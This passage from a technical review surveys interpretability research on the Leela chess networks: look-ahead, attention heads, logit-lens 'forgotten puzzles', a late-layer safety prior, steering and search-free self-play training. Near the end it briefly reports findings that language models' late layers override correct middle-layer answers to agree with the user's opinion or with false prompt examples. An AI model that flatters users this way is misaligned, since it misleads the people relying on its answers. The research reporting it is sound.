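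The large effect on h4 doesn't rule out the possibility that Leela recognizes multi-move patterns, since that would also predict it. The attention head L12H12 is biased toward accepted sacrifices, which somewhat weakens Jenner's argument that the same heads serve many different positions. Unfamiliar combinations would be a better test of whether Leela looks ahead.

The results most directly support look-ahead in Jenner's broad sense. The experiments do not identify the steps by which Leela finds the future move. According to the post, finding evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy even without understanding much about the algorithm. Jenner and colleagues called the findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper, released in June 2024, and "clear evidence" in the conference version. The later description is better as long as multi-move patterns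 have not been ruled out.

The experiments did not test whether Leela searches internally. Every selected puzzle has one clearly best line, and Jenner and colleagues looked only for the moves in that line. They state that they did not examine whether Leela compares that line with others, so they use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search".

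## How many moves ahead and how many alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play to its third move. Cruz used the same modified version of T82 to test whether the fifth and seventh moves also influence the choice of the first move. He also tested whether the network represents a second line when two moves look about equally good.

Cruz reused the earlier puzzles for the 5th move and collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, with looser filters, for the 7th. The weaker network could assign the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela still had to assign at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the 5th or 7th.

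### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move. The first move's target square is 1, and each new target square gets the next number. The knight puzzle, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, is type 112. If Black had replied on another square, the label would be 123. In a 122 puzzle, the third move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

Longer labels work the same way. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent accepts two sacrifices in a row, and the 5th move then lands on a new square. Cruz analysed only types with at least 50 puzzles and found that the effect of patching a future move's target square depended heavily on the type.

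| The last three moves | 3-move type | 5-move type | Effect of patching the last move's target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the follow-up lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The follow-up captures the piece that just replied | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

For the 7th move, the third row was again the weakest and the other two were about equal. The order is so similar at each distance that Cruz suggests the network processes the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves in similar ways. The order is less reliable for moves in the middle of a longer combination.

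The effects shrink for moves further ahead, and patching the 7th move's square had only a small effect in most types. Probe accuracy also falls in type 1123456, from the 3rd move to the 5th and again to the 7th, where the probe does only slightly better than one trained on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Part of this decline may come from how the puzzles were chosen. The filters do not ensure that Leela would find the 7th move even after reaching that position, and a probe is unlikely to predict a move that the network would not choose. The probes were also less accurate on the opponent's 4th move than on the player's 5th. Leela may find its own follow-ups without working out the replies, but the 4th move may instead be less predictable because the filters required only the first reply to be obvious.

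### Why L12H12 matters only for some puzzles

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, has its largest effect in type 112. Patching its output in that type lowers the log odds of the right move by 0.73, more than patching any other head does in any three-move type. In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. In type 111, where all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 have larger effects than L12H12.

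Cruz then set individual weights of L12H12 to zero in longer puzzles. In type 11223, the head carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of both the 1st and 3rd moves. In type 11234, it carries this information less strongly and only to the 1st move's square. In some seven-move types, it carries a little information from the 7th move's square to the 1st. In type 122, it carries no information from the 3rd move's square. Under Cruz's rule, the head responds to a follow-up after an accepted sacrifice, wherever in the combination this occurs, and the later sacrifice takes precedence if there are two. Type 12334 is an exception, because the head uses the 3rd move's square instead of the 5th's.

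The specialisation probably arises because an accepted sacrifice looks bad on its own square. In the knight puzzle, the pawn's control of g6 counts against the move, and the main reason to play it is on h4. The network therefore needs a strong connection between the two squares. When the first move also has some merit on its own square, weaker connections spread over many heads may be enough.

Another head, L12H17, has a similar function in some five-move puzzles. Unlike L12H12, it matters more when the combination does not end in mate. Leela therefore seems to use several partly specialised components to connect future moves to the present one.

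### Two lines at once

To study alternatives, Cruz needed positions in which Leela was undecided between two moves and each led to a predictable line. He searched all 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and kept 609, about one in 6,700. The main conditions were:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves at least 30%. Once that move is on the board, it gives the reply at least 70%, and then the follow-up at least 70%.
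- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- The two first moves and the two follow-ups land on four different squares.

Here, A is the line that Leela slightly prefers and B is the other. Cruz altered each board so that both first moves remained legal but became much less attractive. He then patched one square at a time from the altered board into the original. If the network represents both lines, patching the square of B's follow-up move should make A's first move more likely, and vice versa.

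Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A, which is unsurprising because the policy head reads B's score from that square. Patching the target square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too. Patching A's squares favoured B in the same way. Cruz's plots cover 267 of the 609 puzzles, divided into four types with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line, partly because Leela's probability was already divided between two moves. They were largest in the types to which L12H12 responds strongly.

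This is good evidence that one forward pass can contain the follow-ups of two different first moves, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. Move probabilities add up to 1, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. Suppose moves A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers only B's raw score by 1, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, even though A's raw score has not changed. Two multi-move patterns, each with its own conditions, would therefore produce the same result without comparing the moves.

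L12H12 treated the two lines separately, passing information from A's follow-up to A's first move and from B's follow-up to B's. Cruz also looked for type-112 puzzles in which Leela's two top moves both lead to mate in two, found none on Lichess, and constructed some. Leela did not always choose either mate in these positions, and L12H12 also linked the mating square of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign of a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could equally mean that the head connects any promising mating square with any promising first move, even if they belong to different lines.

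### Tracing a candidate move through BT4

Patching a whole square can show that it holds important information, but not what the information is. To find out, Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements, with only a few active components, for BT4's feed-forward layers as well as its attention layers. For a feed-forward layer, the replacement computes

z = Top-K(W_E · x + b_E), ŷ = W_D · z + b_D.

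Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer on one square, and *z* contains 16,384 numbers, one per component. The Top-K step keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero, so the output ŷ, which approximates the layer's real output, is a sum of 30 contributions. The attention layers have a similar replacement, in which each component carries a single number between squares.

Lin and colleagues call these components features. Some have a simple meaning, such as "there is an enemy knight here". Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's own neurons. Each replacement reproduces at least 60% of the variation in its layer's output, so the features may miss some of the layer's computations.

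To trace a candidate move *m*, Lin and colleagues run BT4 on the position and remove one active feature at a time from its vectors. The effect of feature *f* is the resulting change in the move's probability:

Eff(f, m) = P(m without f) − P(m).

They keep the most influential features, 200 of them in their main case study. They then remove each feature again and measure how much the activity of later features changes. If a later feature's activity changes by more than about 10%, they link the two. The resulting graph is the move's pathway. The interventions act on BT4 itself, so the measured effects are real even where the replacement layers miss something.

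One of their examples has the same combination as the knight puzzle. The pathway for knight to g6 contains a feature for the h7 pawn's control of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. An attention feature in layer 14 carries information about the attack back to g6. This supports the earlier finding about T82 with evidence from a stronger network and a different method.

### A mate in one at 28.8%

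In the main case study, White can give mate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen on h3. The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The network contains the relevant facts. The bishop on d3 controls h7, and three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut these connections, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they subtracted the three features at twice their normal strength, it fell to 0.7%.

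Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, several later features for a queen attack on h7 switched off, and the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. BT4 therefore uses the fact that the rook cannot recapture on h7.

BT4 underrates the mate because of White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in it. Without the pawn, BT4 gives the mate a probability of 91.7%. Removing only the feature that registers the pawn raises the probability almost as much, to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn protects the queen on h3 and makes White's position look safe, which leads BT4 to prefer a more conservative move.

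Their tests support only part of that explanation. Removing the pawn's feature added almost 62 percentage points to the mate and weakened a later feature, associated with a protected queen, by 37%. But suppressing that later feature directly, at double strength, added only 3.6 points to the mate. Marking g7 as exposed to a rook check lowered the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the effect therefore remains unexplained.

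A program that compared lines by their value would stop considering other moves as soon as it found a mate. In this position, BT4 behaves more as if it were adding up considerations, so king safety can outweigh a forced win. Lin and colleagues chose this single position because the network was undecided, and such failures are rare. On Lichess puzzles, BT4 was right in 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five.

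Miłosz and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for mates in four but only 58.0% for mates in five. The steep drop after four moves in their results may therefore be partly due to the choice of puzzles. In a mate in five, the mating move is the 9th, beyond the distance at which Cruz could find much trace of a future move in T82. BT4 is a stronger network and may look further ahead. It may also find the first move of a long mate without representing the mate, for instance because the move exposes the enemy king.

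### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues next compared the pathways for BT4's two most probable moves across many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. **Path overlap** is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. The last column of the table converts the overlap into a number of shared features.

| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
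|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| Confident (the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points) | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Undecided (it leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The other two measures are causal. **Path cohesion** is the average change in a later feature when an earlier feature in the same pathway is removed. **Path coupling** is the same average for features in different moves' pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group, and Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

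The separation is real, but it is less striking for two reasons. In a confident position, the second move has a probability of at most 10%, so its "pathway" belongs to an unlikely move. The policy head also computes each move's score from its start and destination squares, so information about different moves tends to end up in different places, regardless of how the network computed it. The larger overlap between moves that start from the same square fits this explanation.

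### What internal search would require

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that searches without an outside program. It has to evaluate positions, generate new ones from them while tracking the board, and pass the results back to the root. It writes the search tree out as text, so each step gets its own forward passes. T82 and BT4 would have to do all of these steps in a single forward pass.

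In a network of that kind, the following signs would separate internal search from look-ahead along a line.

| Sign | How to test for it | Evidence in Leela |
|---|---|---|
| It represents several lines in one forward pass | Damage one line's follow-up and see whether the other line's first move gains | Found for two lines in selected puzzles |
| It chooses between lines by their value | Make the end of one line better or worse and see whether the choice and the predicted result change together | A few hand-made positions, unpublished |
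| It takes the opponent's best reply into account | Add a reply that refutes the line and look for its influence on the first move | Probes find replies, but patching shows no direct role |
| It drops refuted lines | Check whether a refuted line loses its influence in later layers while another takes over | No direct test |
| It reuses one procedure at every depth | Train on short lines only and test on longer ones | Some heads serve several depths, but nothing shows a repeated step |

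The best evidence about value comes from an experiment that Jenner described to Filan. He and his co-authors set up a few positions in which either of two moves starts a mating sequence. The value head still predicted a win when they intervened on one of these moves, but not when they intervened on both. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum, as minimax does for the player's own moves. They never found a way to run the test on many puzzles.

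The result would also occur if the network added up the mates it detects instead of taking a maximum, because a win probability cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the winning chance is 12% without a mate, and each mate the network detects adds 5 to the log odds. One mate then gives 95% and two give 99.97%, so removing one barely changes the prediction, while removing both returns it to 12%. A position with two lines of clearly different value, such as a forced draw and a win, would be more informative, since a maximum and a sum would then give different answers.

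The policy head does not always choose the line that the value head rates higher. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which the right move ranks first in some intermediate layer but not in the output. In 97.0% of them, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. The value head evaluates each position in a separate forward pass, so this information may not have been available when Leela chose its move. But if the policy head compares lines by value within one pass, its estimates in these puzzles must differ from the value head's.

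No experiment has tracked a refuted line through the network's layers. The false rook defence in BT4 comes closest, because features for the queen's attack switched off once h7 appeared defended, but it involves only a single recapture by a piece already on the board. A clearer case would be a sacrifice that fails only because of a reply two or three moves later. The network would have to find the reply, lower the sacrifice's score because of it, and raise the score of the best remaining move. If it didn't find the reply, it could still reject the sacrifice by applying a learned exception.

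L12H12 responds to similar patterns at the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves, which is some evidence of a general, **reusable procedure**. But the head is in layer 12 and runs only once per forward pass. It can fetch information from whichever follow-up matters, but it cannot step from the 7th move to the 5th, then the 3rd, then the 1st. Each layer has its own weights, so a network that repeats a step has to learn it again in every layer that uses it. For this reason, a commenter on Jenner's post asked whether giving all layers the same weights would encourage search.

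*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) gives good evidence of reuse. Its networks are shown a graph in which several equally long branches leave a central node, and must name the first node on the branch that leads to a given end point. Each network trains on branches of a single length. Language models trained on problems needing five steps could also solve some that needed six, seven or eight, although models trained directly on those lengths never did better than guessing. A network that had learned only five-step patterns would not be expected to succeed at eight. An equivalent chess experiment would train a network on mates in up to three moves and test it on mates in four. Leela's training games include both, so its accuracy on long mates is not enough to establish whether it reuses what it learned from shorter ones.

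The graph experiments also show that a network can look ahead without comparing branches. Xu and colleagues found that the small transformers that succeeded on graphs with three or more branches concentrated their attention on the correct path, working back from the end point. Those that failed spread it almost evenly over all branches. A chess network that works back from an attractive mate to a move that prepares it would not need to evaluate the alternatives either.

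Separate pathways are therefore compatible with search but are little evidence for it. Any search within 15 layers would have to examine candidate moves in parallel. The commenter on Jenner's post suggested looking for a form of beam search, which follows a few promising lines at once. Such a search could keep its lines separate until the policy head compares their scores, so we would expect low path coupling. But a collection of heuristics that scores each move separately would also have low coupling.

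Low coupling is evidence against one kind of search, in which a good result on one line ends the examination of others early. Conventional engines avoid most of the work of searching this way. In the mate-in-one position, the features that supported the mate did not suppress the pawn capture, which remained BT4's first choice.

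## Correct moves found inside the network and then overridden

T82 sometimes ranks the winning move first in an intermediate layer and then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. They argue that the network finds the solution by looking ahead, but that a learned preference for safe play then overrides it. BT4's missed mate in one may have a similar cause.

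### Reading a policy from every layer

The evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It applies a network's output head to the vectors of an earlier layer, which shows what the network would output if it stopped there. Leela's policy head uses the vectors of all 64 squares, whereas a language model predicts the next token from a single token's vector, so the lens gives a probability for every legal move at every layer of Leela.

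T82 needs an adapted version, because each of its layers normalises the vectors (rescales them to a standard size) after every step. If *h* is a square's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes

h′ = Norm(α · h + Attention(h)), then h″ = Norm(α · h′ + FeedForward(h′)),

with α ≈ 2.34. A vector taken from layer 5 has missed the rescaling in nine later layers, and the policy head has learned to read vectors that went through all of it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of the later layers to zero but left the rescaling in place. Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer. Such decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements that matter here.

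The 16 resulting policies then played a tournament. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 14 is the last.

| Policy read from | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Output | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then hardly changes until layer 11. The last three layers add 1,151 points, 598 of them from the final layer.

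In the first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked whether networks refine their answers gradually. Playing strength improves steadily across the layers, but a middle layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the correlation rises sharply only from about layer 12. The probabilities stay about equally spread out in every layer, so the network reorders its moves late instead of gradually concentrating probability on one. Some of the middle layers' weakness may come from the lens, because training never required those layers to produce a playable move.

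### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probability of this move is 46% after layer 0 and 88% by layer 12, but it falls to 31% at layer 13 and 6% at the output. T82 gives its highest probability, 37%, to retreating the queen to c8, a move that loses.

To collect more examples, Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept 8,648 in which the right first move ranks first in some intermediate layer but not at the output, and compared them with 23,601 that T82 solves. T82 also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the position arose, so it could finish every one of these combinations if given the first move.

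Of the 8,648 puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The solution's first move gives check in 76.9% of the puzzles and is a capture in 77.9%. T82 instead plays a quiet move in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two.

The filters select for sacrifices, but this only partly explains why so many forgotten puzzles involve one. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and various widths.

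Some cases are less dramatic than the queen capture on f1. In one puzzle, the final probabilities are 36.0% for the winning queen sacrifice and 36.1% for a pawn move. Any network that keeps revising its move probabilities will sometimes drop a correct move by a small margin, so the number of forgotten puzzles alone doesn't show a systematic cause. The strong tilt towards sacrifices is better evidence of one.

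### Whether look-ahead found the solution

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing L12H12's attention weight from that square to the 1st move's target reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the f1 example, this change cut the mate's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

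So T82 represents the follow-up in these puzzles too. It is harder to establish whether the right move ranked first because of the follow-up. After layer 0 in the f1 example, four queen captures, including the mating move, shared 98% of the probability. Most forgotten solutions are captures, so a crude preference for captures can rank the right move first by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this more strictly. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13, then cut the L12H12 weight. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. L13H3, one of the further heads Cruz had identified, partly performs the same function. Cutting the corresponding weight in both heads displaced the right move in 44.4% of the puzzles.

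These are lower bounds, because information about the follow-up can also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead, or something that uses the same squares and heads, supports many of the intermediate solutions. In the remaining 55.6%, the move may have had enough support from other sources.

The repeated experiments also cannot distinguish look-ahead from multi-move patterns. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. raises the same objection to the original experiments. If T82 relies on such patterns, it may recognise a familiar sacrifice in its middle layers and then apply the exceptions too widely in its last layers.

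The value head's output casts some doubt on the claim that T82 has solved these puzzles internally. The output favors the right move in 97.0% of them, but that figure comes from separate forward passes run with the move already on the board. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the f1 example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance before the queen capture and 99.8% after it.

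Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate with the Bellman equation, which relates a position's value V to the values of the positions that can follow:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m) · V(position after m),

where π(m) is the probability of playing move *m*, and all values are from the same player's point of view. With T82's own move probabilities, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The right move still has an average probability of 16.9%, and it contributes more than half of the 23.0%.

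The value head thus evaluates these positions roughly as if the policy head were going to choose the moves. This is still a mistake, because the value head learned from games played by an engine with search, which would usually have found the win. If the middle layers had established that a win exists, that information did not reach the value output. Applying the value head to the intermediate vectors would test more directly whether they ever contained it.

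### Steering the network away from safe play

The right move tends to lose its top rank very late. It ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles at layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. Only the final feed-forward step follows, and it cannot bring in information from other squares.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which include scores for king safety and for threats against pieces. For a concept *c*, they defined a layer's preference as

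Δc = Σ_m π(m) · (c(position after m) − c(present position)),

where π(m) is now the layer's probability for move *m*. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 11 centipawns. In 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king. The late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

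Sandmann and colleagues call this tendency a safety prior. A prior here is a preference that is right on average in the training data, regardless of the details of the current position.

They tested its influence by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's vectors. For each concept and layer, they computed how small changes in the vectors would alter the final preference Δc, and averaged the result over positions and squares to get a direction *v* of length 1. They then replaced the vector on every square with

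h + α · (average length of h) · v.

A negative α reduces the weight the network gives the concept. The best setting was α = −0.5, applied to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On the unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that T82 had missed and failed 129 that T82 had solved, which raised accuracy from 88.6% to 92.5%. Choosing α on one half of the puzzles and testing it on the other gave 92.4%. Sandmann and colleagues then applied the setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it, and recovered 71.7% of them.

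The recovery rate is high, but the intervention is imprecise. Nearly all the forgotten solutions (98.3%) begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves would recover some of them. Concepts that distinguish those moves well tended to steer the network better, with a correlation of 0.45. But the concept of the opponent's threats worked better than this correlation predicts, so the type of move doesn't fully explain the results.

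The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so in those cases steering cannot have restored an earlier layer's first choice. The published percentages imply that about 450 of T82's 1,144 failures on the unfiltered set were forgotten puzzles, and that no layer ranked the right moves first in the other 60%.

Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence for an override. It was nearly as effective as steering at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues followed the right move's probability through the layers in 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered. The probability barely changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer, which stopped lowering the right move's probability in most of these puzzles. Early steering therefore worked mainly by reducing the final layer's suppression of the right move.

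### What the search would have recommended

The search that the policy head learned to imitate finds nearly all of the moves the head misses, so errors in the search are unlikely to explain the misses. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings from the run that produced T82's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles.

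The search succeeds partly because its settings make it try every legal move at least once. The value head usually gives a high score to the position after the right move, so the search visits that move more often.

If these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have penalised T82's answers. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the network and not in its training objective. This rules out the search target as the cause, but not the choice of training positions. The puzzles probably never occurred in the training data, so T82's answers depend on what it learned from more ordinary positions, where a sacrifice that looks unsound usually is.

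The final layer also does far more good than harm. Without it, the network would keep some sacrifices that it now discards, but it would play much worse chess overall. Even among these difficult puzzles, the final layer corrects a wrong first choice at layer 13 in about 5,500 of the solved ones and discards a right one in about 3,800 of the forgotten ones. It raises the cross-entropy with the search target from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved puzzles, which are almost three times as numerous.

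Search repairs most of the damage. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version whose move probabilities came from layer 13, and counted how often each played the right first move.

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten, normal engine | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, normal engine | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
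| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |

The override thus costs the engine extra search but seldom the right move. A policy head that plays alone has no such correction.

In the forgotten puzzles, information about a winning follow-up influences the network's choice of move but doesn't determine it. Evidence that a network represents the right line is therefore not enough to predict its move.

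Sandmann and colleagues have not identified how the network implements the safety prior. Their interventions cover only one network, and Stockfish's terms are human approximations of whatever T82 represents. The researchers point to similar findings in language models, where the middle layers contain a readable right answer but the late layers replace it with one that agrees with false examples in the prompt or with the user's opinion. It is an open question whether this also happens to answers that a language model has worked out step by step, as in mathematics.

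### Self-play without search

Steering corrects the network from outside. Miłosz and colleagues tried to get a similar correction by training BT4 further. They see two mismatches between imitating a search and playing without one:

- **The target.** A player without search needs the move that gives it the best chance of winning, and visit counts are only a noisy guide to that.
- **The positions.** The training games came from an engine with search. A weaker player without search gets into different positions, including the consequences of its own mistakes, and has had less practice in them.

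Self-play without search addresses both. BT4 played 1,024 games at once, choosing each move at random according to its policy head's probabilities. (In some runs, the choice became less random as the value head grew more certain of the result.) The training judged each move by its advantage,

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where *s* and *s′* are the positions before and after the move, and *v* is the value head's chance of a win plus half its chance of a draw. The subtraction from 1 is necessary because the opponent is to move in *s′*. If the position after a move looks better than the position before it suggested, training raises the probability of that move.

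This rule suits the kind of error in the forgotten puzzles, where the value head correctly evaluates the position as winning one move later. The training can pass that later evaluation back to the policy head. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that the training restores overridden moves as steering does, but they did not check this by tracing moves through BT4's layers.

On its own, the rule has a serious side effect. It raises the probability of whichever move currently looks best, and moves that BT4 stops playing can no longer prove their worth. Without any safeguard, BT4 ended up with 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves of the game. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

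loss = −A · log π(a) + β · Σ_b π₀(b) · log(π₀(b) / π(b)).

Here *a* is the move played, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original BT4 policy, and the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. The sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and has the same form as the penalty that Grill and colleagues found implicit in AlphaZero's visit counts. Its weight β was 0.01 in the main runs. The full loss also has a term for the value head.

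Suppose the original network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and training reduces the second to 0.1%. The forward divergence is then 2.09, and it grows without limit as the second move's probability approaches zero. The reverse divergence, which swaps π₀ and π, is 0.50 and approaches only 0.51. Penalizing the forward divergence therefore keeps the second move available, whereas the policy could drop it under the reverse divergence for a small, bounded penalty.

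Miłosz and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps, about two million positions, and compared several safeguards. The usual choice, an entropy bonus, rewards the policy for spreading probability over all legal moves, good or bad. The table gives the results for self-play with the adjustable randomness and for the network they trained only on puzzle solutions.

| Training after imitation | Puzzles solved | Mate in four | Change in Elo |
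|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BT4) | 93.9% | 77.2% | 0 |
| Self-play, no safeguard | 94.1% | 79.2% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 81.6% | −6 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.8% | 81.3% | +16 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.9% | 81.4% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | Not reported | −258 |

The puzzle results are reliable because the suite has 100,000 puzzles and the margin of error is about 0.15 percentage points. The Elo gains are less certain. Each has a margin of error of about 8 points and comes from one training run, and Miłosz and colleagues chose the settings from a larger number of attempts. The forward and reverse penalties lead to equal playing strength.

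The loss of 258 points after training on puzzles alone is also a reason to be cautious about steering, which Sandmann and colleagues tested on puzzles. A network that gives less weight to the opponent's threats finds more sacrifices in positions where a sacrifice is known to work, but it could easily play worse in whole games, where most sacrifices don't work.

### Near misses and deeper look-ahead

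Miłosz and colleagues' analysis favours a more modest explanation for the improvement on mates in four than that BT4 had learned to look further ahead. They examined 6,840 positions in which the original BT4 played a wrong move and sorted them by the probability it had given the right move.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
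| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

These figures hold for both the forward and the reverse penalty. The right move had already ranked second in 71% of the errors, and the training corrected 29% of those. It corrected none in which the right move had ranked sixth or lower. The wrong move had typically led by 6.5 percentage points in the errors it corrected, compared with 24 points in those it did not. Miłosz and colleagues call this "near-miss promotion".

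With the forward penalty, BT4 solved 1,405 puzzles that it had previously failed, but it also failed 383 that it had previously solved. In one position, only a double check gives mate, and the training raised the probability of a different, losing check from 31% to 60%.

Deeper look-ahead should have uncovered at least a few moves that BT4 had almost ruled out, especially sacrifices whose benefit comes late. No such move appeared in 390 positions, which is fairly strong evidence that this training mostly reorders moves near the top. Miłosz and colleagues also set the learning rate of BT4's last layer more than three times as high as that of the earlier layers, which makes it easier to reorder moves at the end of the network than to change how the network analyses a position.

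Many of the forgotten puzzles are near misses of this kind. The right move has a median probability of 15.9% at T82's output, so it is often close enough to the top move that it could overtake it. However, T82 is a different network from BT4, and BT4's rates may differ.

A longer training run might do more. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the 5% threshold to the network having to play a move before training can reward it. But BT4 would have met almost none of the test positions in its own games, so the threshold also reflects how little 2,000 steps changed its judgement of unfamiliar positions. Sandmann and colleagues expect a related limit in language models that learn from their own successful chains of reasoning, because these models can learn only from solutions they already occasionally produce.

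No one has yet compared BT4's internal representations before and after the self-play training. If probes like Cruz's predicted the 7th or 9th move more accurately afterwards, and interventions on those moves' squares had larger effects, the training would have deepened BT4's look-ahead after all.

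## Tests on positions unlike the training data

Stored patterns and look-ahead can lead to the same moves on familiar positions, but they should give different results on unfamiliar ones. A player who relies on patterns should get worse as fewer of them apply, while an odd arrangement of pieces should do little harm to a player who works through the moves, since that requires only the rules and a way to judge the final position.

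How well a network plays strange positions is weak evidence of whether it calculates. It may play them well without calculating, because a strange position may consist of familiar parts (a third queen attacks along the same lines as the first). It may also calculate and still play badly, because calculation ends in an evaluation, and a learned evaluation can fail on unfamiliar positions. Learned computations can also break down on unusual inputs, as the counters of Tsilivis and colleagues did. Even the Go program KataGo, which runs an explicit search and plays far better than any human, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat.

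### Composed chess problems

Composers usually design chess problems to be hard to guess, which makes them a natural test. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela wasn't trained to do. The final test therefore used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

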